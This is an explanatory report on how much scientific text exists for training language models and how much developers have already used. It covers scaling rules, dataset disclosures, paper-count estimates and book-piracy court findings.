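# Running out of scientific text for training language models, and what it means for forecasts of AI progress

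## What language models learn from text, and what running out means

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from text that people have written, mostly web pages, but also books, scientific papers, news and computer code. AI developers have enlarged their training sets far faster than people write new text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training sets grow by more than 50 percent a year and the world's stock of text by about 7 percent. If both rates continued, training sets would soon need more text than exists. The worry is greatest for technical writing, because specialists produce it slowly and developers especially want it.

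Whether a shortage would slow AI down is a separate question. People use "running out" to make at least four different claims, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

### Tokens, loss and parameters

A model reads text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so an 8,000-word paper is roughly 10,000 tokens.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program checks which token the human writer used. The prediction error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a 50 percent chance, and 2.3 if the model gave it a 10 percent chance. The program adjusts the model's parameters,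 the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss slightly. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters.

This procedure rewards only prediction, so a model learns facts, notation and ways of arguing only as far as they help it predict the next token. This is also the simplest reason to expect scientific text to be useful for training, because a model that can do a derivation can predict its last line much more easily than one that can't.

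### How much text a training run needs

Developers measure the computation used in training, called compute, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A good approximation is C = 6ND, where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

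With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a bigger model or use more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the split that gives the lowest loss. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but gave Chinchilla a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

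Putting D = 20N into the compute formula gives D = √(20C/6), the form Villalobos and colleagues used when they revised their projections in 2024. A developer who uses a hundred times more compute therefore wants ten times more text.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached the rule by three methods. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, an attempt to replicate the work, found that the equation used in one of them fits the data poorly. The other two methods do not use that equation and also give near-equal growth in model size and training data, so the rough ratio still holds. A more important limitation here is that Hoffmann and colleagues assumed a corpus larger than the training run, so the rule applies only to fresh text and gives no guidance for a developer who has run out of it.

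Most developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. They pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. So they choose a smaller model than the rule recommends and train it on more text, which is called overtraining. The figures below come from Hoffmann and colleagues and from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*.

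| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |

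Among models that anyone can download, the ratio of training tokens to parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by August 2025 recent ones were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Overtraining is most extreme in small models. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was trained at close to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. At the same compute, overtraining by a factor of five also raises the demand for tokens by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

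An epoch is one full pass through the training set. A developer who has 1 trillion distinct tokens and makes four passes has a dataset size of 1 trillion, but D in the compute formula is 4 trillion. The two numbers used to be nearly the same. Epoch AI lists about one epoch for almost every model in its table, with LLaMA-65B at 1.09 because Meta sampled some sources more than once. The gap widens when developers run short of text and repeat what they have.

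### Why developers prize papers and textbooks

According to Villalobos and colleagues, the well-regarded training sets of 2022 drew about half their text from scraped web pages and social media, 15 to 20 percent from books, and 10 to 20 percent from scientific papers. Developers included that much specialist writing because models trained on it performed better.

Later work is more specific about which specialist writing helps. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia's engineers rated documents from 0 to 3 for educational content and sorted the best by subject and by level, from elementary school to graduate study. Giving extra weight to highly educational text at high-school and undergraduate level helped most. That is the level of textbooks rather than research papers, though the result may partly reflect the level of the questions in the usual tests. It is a reason to be careful about the habit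 of treating papers and textbooks as one resource.

*propella-1* (2026), a study of automatic document annotation, found substantially higher rates of excellent quality, analytical reasoning and high educational value in a collection of text from PDF files, the format in which papers, theses and reports circulate. Careful collection also makes text more useful for training. Models trained on *OpenWebMath* (2023), 14.7 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, learned more per token than models trained on earlier mathematical sets.

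### Quality has no agreed measure

All of this assumes that good text can be identified. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues counted text as high-quality if it had passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review for a paper, years of correction by editors for a Wikipedia article, or upvotes for a web page. Their 2024 revision defined text as higher-quality if training a model on it gives better performance than training on the same amount of other text, but they conceded that no standard measure of this exists.

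A 2022 figure for "high-quality text" and a 2024 figure count different things. The 2022 definition depends on where a text came from, so a researcher can estimate the amount from catalogues. The 2024 definition depends on how the text affects a model, which varies with the model, the tests and the rest of the training set. A dull peer-reviewed paper meets the 2022 definition but may not meet the 2024 one, while a hobbyist's clear explanation of Fourier series that nobody upvoted may meet only the 2024 one.

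Developers leave the judgement to classifiers, small programs that score billions of pages. Two public ones dominate. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small model learned to copy the grades. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024), which compares the two classifiers for a Chinese dataset, notes that this grading favours grade-school and middle-school material. The DCLM classifier gives high scores to pages that resemble a chosen set of good examples, mainly instructions and answers. The two classifiers disagree a lot. When Nvidia's researchers ran both on one snapshot of the web for *Nemotron-CC* (2024), only 368 websites were in both classifiers' top 1,000.

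These programs score pages partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the content. Scores rose for all three classifiers they tried, and between 5 and just over 7 percent of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier. Part of the error comes from the language model that did the original grading. On 100 documents they picked for large score changes, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than that model did.

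In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that filtering web pages with a classifier of the DCLM type improved models' scores on a test of school science questions, but strict filtering often made the models worse at predicting the classifier's own good examples. Training on the filtered pages could even beat training on the good examples directly. The classifier ranks a page by how likely it is among the good examples divided by how likely it is on the ordinary web, so it favours pages that are unlike the web as much as pages that are like the examples. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifier measures something closer to style or subject than to quality. Most of their experiments used models of 350 million parameters and one easy test, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

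Filtering still improves models, and pages about science score among the highest of the 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined. But developers keep changing what they count as good text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a custom classifier that beat both public ones on three in-house evaluations. People who estimate how much good text remains also have to choose what counts as good, and they often don't state their choice.

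### How the question arose in 2022

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, when the largest models were trained on about 300 billion. A widely read blog post, "chinchilla's wild implications", concluded that text would soon become the bottleneck, but it relied on the equation that Epoch AI later found to be poor.

The question of running out came up sooner and more concretely for technical text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, June 2022) presented Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science. Minerva was made by further training PaLM, an existing general model, on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text: 17.5 billion from web pages with mathematical notation and 21.0 billion from arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and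 computer scientists post their papers. Minerva set records, and forecasters trying to predict the next year's scores asked how much more text of this kind there was. They thought there was not much more on arXiv.

Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 2 million papers, nearly everything on arXiv up to February 2021, but trained their model on only 1.2 million of them. They dropped papers that were longer than 75,000 tokens, had no section headings or were empty after processing, and they cut the appendices from the rest.

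### Four claims that people confuse

A person who says that AI is running out of scientific text may mean any of these:

- Developers have trained on all of it once.
- Developers cannot get any more of it.
- Further passes through it no longer help.
- Models have stopped becoming more capable.

No claim on this list implies the one after it, and Minerva is a convenient case for seeing why.

It is hard to say when a model has trained on all the available scientific text once. The largest Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, processed only 26 billion tokens of the technical set, or about 0.6 of a pass through the arXiv portion, while the smallest made nearly four passes. A developer who has finished a first pass can still look for more text, such as papers that a filter threw out, books that nobody has scanned, journals behind a paywall, and whatever researchers write next year, though price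 or law is often an obstacle. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full-time would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They also estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of text, most of it private and little of it likely to resemble a textbook.

A developer that can't get any more text can still train again on the text it already has, as Google did with the smaller Minerva models. Developers have to find out by experiment how many passes are worth making, and it may be more than one.

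If another pass through the text adds nothing, a model has learned what it can from that text under that method of training, but it can still improve in other ways. Google raised the largest Minerva model's score on a mathematics test from 33.6 to 50.3 percent without any new text, by having it attempt each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text that models write themselves, or on problems whose answers a program can check. AlphaGeometry, a system for geometry problems, trained on synthetic data alone.

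The term "data wall" usually means a weaker version of the last claim, that progress will slow because the supply of useful human text cannot grow along with computing power. Epoch AI's researchers distinguished this slowdown from running out of text from the start. In November 2022, in *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026 if trends continued, but they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20 percent. That estimate came from a poll of a few team members, so it deserves little weight as a measurement. It also refers to growth in training compute, so forecasting what models will be able to do takes a further step.

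## How much scientific text exists

Nobody has counted all the world's scientific text. Some researchers estimate it by multiplying the number of papers by their average length, and others add up the papers they have collected. In 2022 the first method gave an estimate of up to 1.3 trillion tokens, while the papers Meta collected for its science model Galactica came to 88 billion. Most of the difference is papers whose full text Meta did not have. A later crawl of academic websites found nearly a trillion tokens of English PDFs, though many of the PDFs may not be papers.

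### Multiplying papers by length

The larger figure, roughly 170 million papers, comes from an appendix to a 2022 study by Villalobos and colleagues. They started from a published estimate that the web held 114 million scientific articles in English in 2014. To update it, they used Web of Science, an index of journals, which listed 82 million papers, 55 million of them published before 2014. The index had grown by about half, and they assumed that the rest of the literature had grown at the same rate, so they multiplied 114 million by 1.5.

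They estimated the length of a paper using an average document size of 30 kilobytes, taken from the paper describing the Pile, an open training set, and 200 words per kilobyte. That makes 6,000 words per paper and 1.02 trillion words in total. They give the total as a range of 0.6 to 1 trillion. They don't derive the lower figure, but the original 114 million papers at the same length would come to 0.68 trillion words. At 0.8 words per token, the range is 0.75 to 1.3 trillion tokens.

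Even the upper figure is small compared with what developers now use. Qwen2.5-32B trained on about 14 times as much text. Papers are also a small part of all text. Villalobos and colleagues thought a single well-funded company could very likely obtain 100 trillion words, and papers would be at most 1 percent of that.

Their estimate of all high-quality text also uses the count of papers. They added up the words in digitised books, papers and computer code, assumed that these make up 30 to 50 percent of high-quality text, and scaled the total up to 9 trillion words. If they overcounted the words in papers, the 9 trillion figure is too high as well.

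### The length of an average paper

The average length is the easiest number in this calculation to check, by dividing the tokens in a collection by the number of documents. The largest such check uses the training data for ScholarBERT, a model for extracting information from papers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science*, Hong, Ajith and colleagues (2022) started with 85 million PDFs of journal articles from the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org. They extracted text from about 75 million, and the English-language articles contained 221 billion tokens.

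That is about 2,900 tokens per article, whereas Villalobos and colleagues in effect assumed 7,500. At the shorter length, 170 million papers would contain 0.5 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. The 2,900 figure is an underestimate if some of the 75 million articles were not in English. It may also be low because journals publish letters, editorials and book reviews, which are much shorter than research papers.

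Papers on arXiv are far longer. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) counted 35 billion tokens in 2 million arXiv papers, or 17,500 tokens each. The arXiv papers in Minerva's training set average the same length. *Galactica*'s counts for PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, give about 7,700 tokens per paper. So the length Villalobos and colleagues assumed suits biomedical papers but is probably too long for journal articles as a whole.

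These averages also depend on how people process the text. Two teams made training text from papers in Semantic Scholar, a research search engine run by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *S2ORC*, got about 2,000 tokens per paper, and Taylor and colleagues got about 6,000. Lo and colleagues removed tables, equations, captions, footnotes and paragraphs with too many symbols. Taylor and colleagues left out papers from journals with a low impact factor and made every digit a separate token, so the number 737612.62 takes nine tokens. The two teams did not use the same set of papers, so processing explains only part of the threefold difference.

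The choice of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a smaller effect. In *INDUS*, Bhattacharjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) built a tokenizer from scientific text. It produced 8 percent fewer tokens than a general-purpose tokenizer on a sample from PubMed Central.

### Where the full texts go missing

Lo and colleagues published a count at each stage of their work, which makes S2ORC a good place to see how a very large number of papers turns into a small amount of text. They began with about 200 million records, each grouping the known versions of one paper. They removed 80.0 million that had fewer than 100 characters of text and 15.2 million that were not in English, and they finished with 81.1 million papers. (The published numbers leave about 23 million records unexplained.)

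Ai2 had a PDF for 28.9 million of these papers. Lo and colleagues released full text only for the 8.1 million that were open access, meaning free for anyone to read. They trained a model on this text, which came to 16.4 billion tokens after cleaning, a little over 1 percent of the upper estimate for all English papers.

The biggest losses came from missing files and closed access. Almost two-thirds of the 81.1 million papers had no PDF, and nearly three-quarters of the PDFs were not open access. Unreadable files were a smaller problem, since the software extracted a bibliography from 27.6 million of the 28.9 million PDFs. Hong and colleagues lost more files this way, about 10 million out of 85 million, because the PDFs were corrupted or badly encoded.

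Galactica's training set similarly includes 48 million papers, but only 8 million of them in full. Taylor and colleagues took only the abstract when a paper was not open access. Of the 88 billion tokens in these papers, the 8 million full texts contain 79 billion and the 40 million abstracts contain 9 billion.

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 170 million papers is about 20 times the number of full texts in the collection. They assumed a somewhat shorter average length, so their total in tokens is about 16 times as large. Missing full texts therefore account for almost all of the gap between the estimate and the collection. Replacing the 40 million abstracts with papers of 7,500 tokens each would add about 300 billion tokens.

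Full text is scarce in other datasets too. *A Survey of Pre-trained Language Models for Processing Scientific Text* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists nine datasets built from research papers. Only three include full text, and the other six have just citations and details such as titles and authors.

Collectors who have the full text of papers may still not be free to share it. Hong and colleagues could train on the Public Resource articles, but they did not have permission to share the whole set. Some licences also rule out commercial use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who built their models at IBM and NASA, used only the part of PubMed Central with a commercial-friendly licence. They got 18.5 billion tokens from it, compared with 23 billion in Galactica's version, so this restriction seems to exclude relatively little biomedical text. They also used full papers from the American Meteorological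 Society and the American Geophysical Union, which added 2.8 billion tokens. Their largest source, with 32.7 billion tokens, was the Astrophysics Data System, a library of astronomy and physics papers that includes everything on arXiv. That is less than Taylor and colleagues counted for arXiv alone, which is another sign that these figures depend heavily on processing.

Language does not explain the gap, because Villalobos and colleagues counted only English articles. Papers in other languages would add to their estimate. S2ORC's 15.2 million discarded records give some idea of how many such papers exist, but the figure is surely an undercount, since Lo and colleagues had already dropped every record without text.

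### A trillion tokens of academic PDFs

Much of the free literature exists only as PDFs on the websites of universities and research institutes. A PDF records where each character sits on the page, and software has to work out their reading order. This was a serious obstacle in 2022, when Taylor and colleagues tried using PDFs from academic sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The extracted text was generally poor, and they kept only about 50,000 documents.

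Three years later Ai2 had a collection about 2,000 times as large. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on Ai2's open language models, describes a crawler that started mainly from academic sites and paper repositories. It obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. It gathered 238 million different PDFs from up to December 2024, and Ai2's engineers then filtered them:

- They dropped spam, documents in other languages, and files that their software could not read properly. This left 160 million.
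- They removed near-duplicates, which left 156 million.
- They removed documents with personal information that nobody had meant to publish, which left 148 million.
- They removed low-quality documents, including any that were more than 30 percent tables or more than 20 percent numbers. This left 108 million.

The final pool has 101 million documents and 972 billion tokens, which is 11 times as many tokens as Galactica's papers and three-quarters of the upper estimate for all English papers. Only 2.3 percent of the PDFs were near-duplicates, so duplication explains little of the pool's size. By contrast, removing repeated text from a collection of ordinary web pages cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

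It is unclear how much of this is scientific text in the strict sense. Ai2 calls the collection academic documents, and academic websites also hold slides, course notes, committee minutes and annual reports. The filter for personal information had to handle documents such as bank statements. The average document is 9,600 tokens long, more than three times ScholarBERT's average for journal articles. That length would fit a collection with many theses and long reports. The filters must also have removed some scientific text, since a technical report full of measurements can be more than 30 percent tables.

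Ai2 used 805 billion tokens from these PDFs in the main stage of pretraining, 13.6 percent of a 5.93-trillion-token mix. For a later stage, it drew on a subset of 28.7 million documents, containing 240 billion tokens, that it rated as higher quality.

The table lists the main counts. Many of the same papers appear in several rows, so the rows cannot be added together.

| Text | Counted by | Documents | Tokens | Date | Access |
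|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English papers, estimated | Villalobos and colleagues | 170 million | 750 billion to 1.3 trillion | 2022 | Mixed |
| English academic PDFs | *Olmo 3* | 101 million | 972 billion | December 2024 | Free to read |
| Journal articles | Hong and colleagues | About 75 million | 221 billion | 2022 | Full set cannot be shared |
| Papers and abstracts | Taylor and colleagues | 48 million, 8 million of them in full | 88 billion | July 2022 | Open access, otherwise abstract only |
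| arXiv papers in that set | Taylor and colleagues | 2 million | 35 billion | July 2022 | Free to read |
| PubMed Central papers in that set | Taylor and colleagues | 3 million | 23 billion | July 2022 | Free to read |
| arXiv papers after filtering | Lewkowycz and colleagues | 1.2 million | 21 billion | February 2021 | Free to read |
| Astronomy and physics library | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Not given | 32.7 billion | 2024 | Mixed |
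| Open-access papers | Lo and colleagues | 8.1 million | 16.4 billion | 2019 | Public dataset |
| Open textbooks and course material | Taylor and colleagues | About 237,000 | 0.5 billion | 2022 | Free to read |

A reasonable estimate for all English papers is 0.5 to 1.3 trillion tokens, with most of the uncertainty coming from the average length of a paper. The total could be lower. The collection behind ScholarBERT has 85 million PDFs, about as many papers as Web of Science lists, so if the two overlap heavily, the indexed journal literature contains only a few hundred billion tokens. A developer can collect at least 79 billion tokens without paying, which is the amount of full text in Galactica's set, and probably several times that, given the size of Ai2's crawl.

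### Textbooks, other books and theses

Textbooks are the obvious source of the high-school and undergraduate text that helped most in the *Nemotron-H* tests, but free ones are scarce. Taylor and colleagues found 647 open textbooks with 94 million tokens, or about 145,000 tokens per book. They also had 185 million tokens from LibreTexts, a free textbook library, 110 million from Wikibooks, 90 million from MIT's published course material, 52 million from Wikiversity and 7 million from Khan Academy. These sources total about 0.54 billion tokens, or 0.6 percent of the number they had from papers.

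Commercial textbooks would add to this, but perhaps less than one might expect. A hundred thousand textbooks of the same length would hold 14.5 billion tokens, less than half of Galactica's count for arXiv. A developer who wants hundreds of billions of tokens at textbook level will need other sources.

Books in general are a much larger source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that there are 10 to 30 million digital books, based on 12 million in Amazon's Kindle shop and 20 million in the Internet Archive's library. They averaged this with a second estimate, based on how many books publishers bring out each year, and arrived at 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words, or roughly 0.8 to 2.3 trillion tokens. The inputs are weak. One is a count of books published per year from 1996, and they say in the appendix that they distrust the figure derived from it. The total covers all kinds of books, with no separate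 figure for science. The researchers guess that only 2 to 20 percent of published books exist in digital form, which would leave a great deal of text unscanned.

Theses and technical reports are harder to count, partly because people who build text datasets have tended to discard them. Lo and colleagues' software worked badly on dissertations, reports and slides, so they tried to filter these out before extracting any text. Ai2's crawl probably contains many of these documents.

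### Medicine and biology dominate

The total for all subjects is misleading for a forecast about mathematics or engineering. Of the 75 million articles that Hong and colleagues used, 45.3 percent are in biomedicine, 23.1 percent in technology and 20.0 percent in the physical sciences. The rest are in social science, the arts and the humanities. If articles were equally long in every field, the physical sciences would account for about 44 billion of the 221 billion tokens and technology for about 51 billion. S2ORC also leans toward biomedicine, with 42.7 percent of its training papers in that field and 7.2 percent in computer science.

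A further problem with mathematical text is that equations are often lost when it is extracted from a PDF. They survive in LaTeX, the markup language most mathematicians and physicists use. The LaTeX source is available for most arXiv papers, and Lo and colleagues processed it for 1.5 million of them. Ai2 kept a separate arXiv set of 21.4 billion tokens alongside its PDFs, mainly because LaTeX preserves the notation. Papers with their mathematics intact therefore amount to roughly 20 to 35 billion tokens, and much of that is physics and computer science. Web pages about mathematics add a similar amount, 34.1 billion tokens in Ai2's pool.

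### How fast the literature grows

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that high-quality text grows by 4 to 5 percent a year. They reasoned that rich countries have spent roughly 2 percent of their income on research for 20 years, so specialists' output should grow about as fast as the world economy. Web of Science counts showed growth of about 4.5 percent a year, which is consistent with this. At that rate, the 170 million papers of 2022 would become about 203 million in 2026. The literature would double in about 16 years, while the training sets in the same study were doubling in about 16 months.

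Some parts of the literature grow faster. According to Ho and colleagues, PubMed, the main catalogue of biomedical papers, grew by almost 2 million entries in 2022, or nearly 6 percent, to 36 million. arXiv received an average of 516 papers a day in May 2022, a rate of about 188,000 a year, which is equal to 9 percent of the 2 million papers in Galactica's training set. At 17,500 tokens per paper, arXiv adds 3.3 billion tokens a year.

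If all English papers contain 1.3 trillion tokens, the upper estimate, and that total grows by 4.5 percent a year, new papers would add about 58 billion tokens a year. Llama 3.1-405B trained on about 270 times that yearly addition. New papers can keep a model's knowledge up to date, but they cannot supply a meaningful share of the extra tokens developers want each year.

Collections of scientific text have grown much faster than the literature. Galactica's had 8 million full texts in 2022, and Ai2's has 101 million documents dating up to the end of 2024. Most of the added text was already on the web, and Ai2 had a better way of finding and reading it. Developers can repeat this kind of gain only while some free PDFs remain uncollected.

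Some new papers contain text written by language models. Taylor and colleagues used Galactica to help write the paper that introduced it, including the abstract and the conclusion. Publication counts do not separate such text out, so growth in the number of papers can overstate growth in human-written text.

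## How much of it AI developers have already used

The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot directly check whether they have trained on all the available scientific text. When Nature asked OpenAI about its sources in 2024, a spokesperson listed publicly available data, partnerships for non-public data, synthetic data and data from AI trainers, but gave no amounts.

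Developers that let anyone download their models disclose more, and they are probably a fair guide to the rest. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its best model was 3 to 6 months behind the leading closed models at reasoning. The companies behind those models are unlikely to have access to much less text than DeepSeek. Lawsuits, publishers' licensing deals and tests on finished models add some evidence about the closed companies.

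### Dataset sizes

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, up from about 1.8 trillion for Llama 2 in 2023. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), a comparison of 23 models, gives the Llama 3 mix as roughly 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages. This breakdown does not list papers separately, so the mathematics and reasoning portion could be mostly homework help or mostly proofs.

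The largest figures since then come from China. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), twice as many as for Qwen2.5. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger of its two V4 models and 32 trillion for the smaller. Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion for *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with a trillion parameters. (Meta gave about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, but that figure includes images as well as text.)

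Three other developers describe their data in useful detail. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the 22-trillion-token training set used to train four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The other two developers are Korean. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one trained on 8.2 trillion.

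The last column of the table shows how much of each training total a developer could cover by using every English paper once, assuming the upper estimate of 1.3 trillion tokens.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Share that all English papers could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 8% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 4% |
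| K2-Horizon (four models) | 2026 | 22 trillion | 6% |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 10% |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion | 16% |

In 2022, papers made up 10 to 20 percent of well-regarded training sets. Keeping that share in a training set the size of Qwen3's would require 3.6 to 7.2 trillion tokens of papers, several times the amount that exists in English. Developers working at this scale have to let the share fall, repeat the papers, or fill the gap with other text such as textbooks, papers in other languages or synthetic data. This result is one of the firmer ones in this section because it doesn't depend on what developers disclose.

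Token totals are a poor guide to how much human writing a developer has used. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's dataset are synthetic, and Alibaba had earlier models write trillions of tokens for Qwen3. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. Motif 3's developers estimate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they tried.

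These totals also cannot be added together, because developers use much of the same text. About 70 percent of Motif 3's training set comes from Nvidia's publicly released Nemotron collections. SK Telecom's English web text, 9.1 trillion tokens before selection, also comes mainly from one of them.

Not every developer is short of text. SK Telecom had 16.2 trillion candidate tokens and used about half of them, because it had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for roughly 70 days and could not train on the rest in that time. It chose the text it expected to teach the model most per token. Of the 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text, it used 3.68 trillion distinct tokens in the first stage of training and 0.22 trillion in the second.

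### What developers count as scientific

The largest disclosed figure for scientific text is in *Intern-S1* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory took Qwen3, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 5 trillion. More than 2.5 trillion of the added tokens came from what the laboratory calls scientific domains. That is about twice the upper estimate for all English papers, so it must include other text, repeated text, or both.

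The dataset covers mathematics, physics, chemistry, life science, earth science and materials science. One of the two kinds of documents it draws on is PDFs, which come from the web and from archived libraries. Filtering out garbled text and duplicate pages removed about 20 percent of the tokens from the archived libraries. The laboratory also scored the web PDFs for educational level and kept about half.

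The second kind is web pages. A large language model labelled a sample of pages by subject, and the laboratory used the labels to train small classifiers, which then searched open training sets and Common Crawl for more pages of the same type. When people checked the results, they found that 50 percent of the selected pages were on the target subjects, up from 2 percent before. The laboratory also had a language model rewrite pages from some websites whose content was informative but badly presented.

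The 2.5 trillion token figure does not separate PDFs from web pages. If the two contributed equally, about 0.6 trillion of those tokens would be off-topic, and part of the remaining 1.9 trillion would be popular articles, course pages and forum answers rather than specialist writing. The figure also counts tokens processed, so any document that the laboratory sampled twice counts twice. It is good evidence that a developer can find trillions of tokens about science, but weak evidence of how many papers the developer has used.

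The laboratory filtered life science text strictly and materials science text loosely, because orders of magnitude more life science text was available. This suggests that even a developer with a very large scientific dataset had already taken much of the materials science text it could find.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), on the laboratory's next model, broadens the category further. The model's training data consists of 6 trillion tokens of text and images with text, including about 270 billion tokens of captions for images from scientific PDFs. The original captions were too short and described the images in too little detail, so the laboratory had other models write new ones. The new captions are synthetic data and contain more than three times as many tokens as all the full-text papers in Galactica's training set.

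SK Telecom's figures are easier to interpret because they list academic papers as a category of their own, with only a small amount of other specialised text such as patents and legal documents. The company trained A.X K2 in stages and gives the planned share of papers in each:

| Stage | Tokens | Academic papers | Tokens of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 trillion | 16.69% | 1,068 billion |
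| 2 | 1.4 trillion | 14.62% | 205 billion |
| 3A | 0.22 trillion | 7.04% | 15 billion |
| 3B and 3C | 0.14 trillion | 5.94% | 8 billion |

The total is about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 16 percent of the training tokens. It is approximate because SK Telecom stopped the first stage before it reached the planned 8 trillion tokens, so the text used may not match the plan exactly. The total also counts a paper again each time it was repeated.

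Even so, 1.3 trillion is as large as the upper estimate for all English papers. *Olmo 3* describes a second, better documented case. Ai2's main training mix included 805 billion tokens from 83.8 million of the 101 million academic PDFs in its pool, or 83 percent. Neither SK Telecom nor Ai2 is among the richest developers. If they can each train on around a trillion tokens of academic documents, the leading companies can too, and developers are probably no longer holding the free part of the literature in reserve.

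The other disclosures are vaguer. Alibaba extracted text from "PDF-like documents" with a model that reads images of pages, and reports that this added trillions of high-quality tokens. English papers alone could not supply that much, so the documents probably include books, manuals, reports and text in other languages. DeepSeek prioritized scientific papers and technical reports when collecting long documents for V4, but did not disclose their share. K2-Horizon's developers list scientific literature among the main kinds of text in pretraining.

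### Books in the court records

Some of the best evidence about closed developers comes from copyright cases, because a company has to give internal records to the other side. The most informative case about books is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which a group of authors brought in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books. About 200,000 came from a collection called Books3, at least 5 million from Library Genesis (LibGen), and at least 2 million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

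Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The number of works is much smaller than 7 million partly because many of the files were duplicates and the settlement covered only books with a timely US copyright registration.

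The 7 million copies would contain 0.7 trillion tokens at 100,000 tokens (about 80,000 words) per book, or 1 trillion at 145,000 tokens, the average for an open textbook. Both figures overstate the amount of distinct text because they include the duplicates. The works in the settlement would contain about 48 billion tokens at 100,000 tokens each. The 2022 estimate for all digital books was 0.8 to 2.3 trillion tokens, so the downloads alone could have given Anthropic a substantial part of that text.

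Developers do not necessarily train on all the text they hold. The ruling establishes that Anthropic trained models on selections from its library, but it does not give the number of tokens used to train any particular Claude model.

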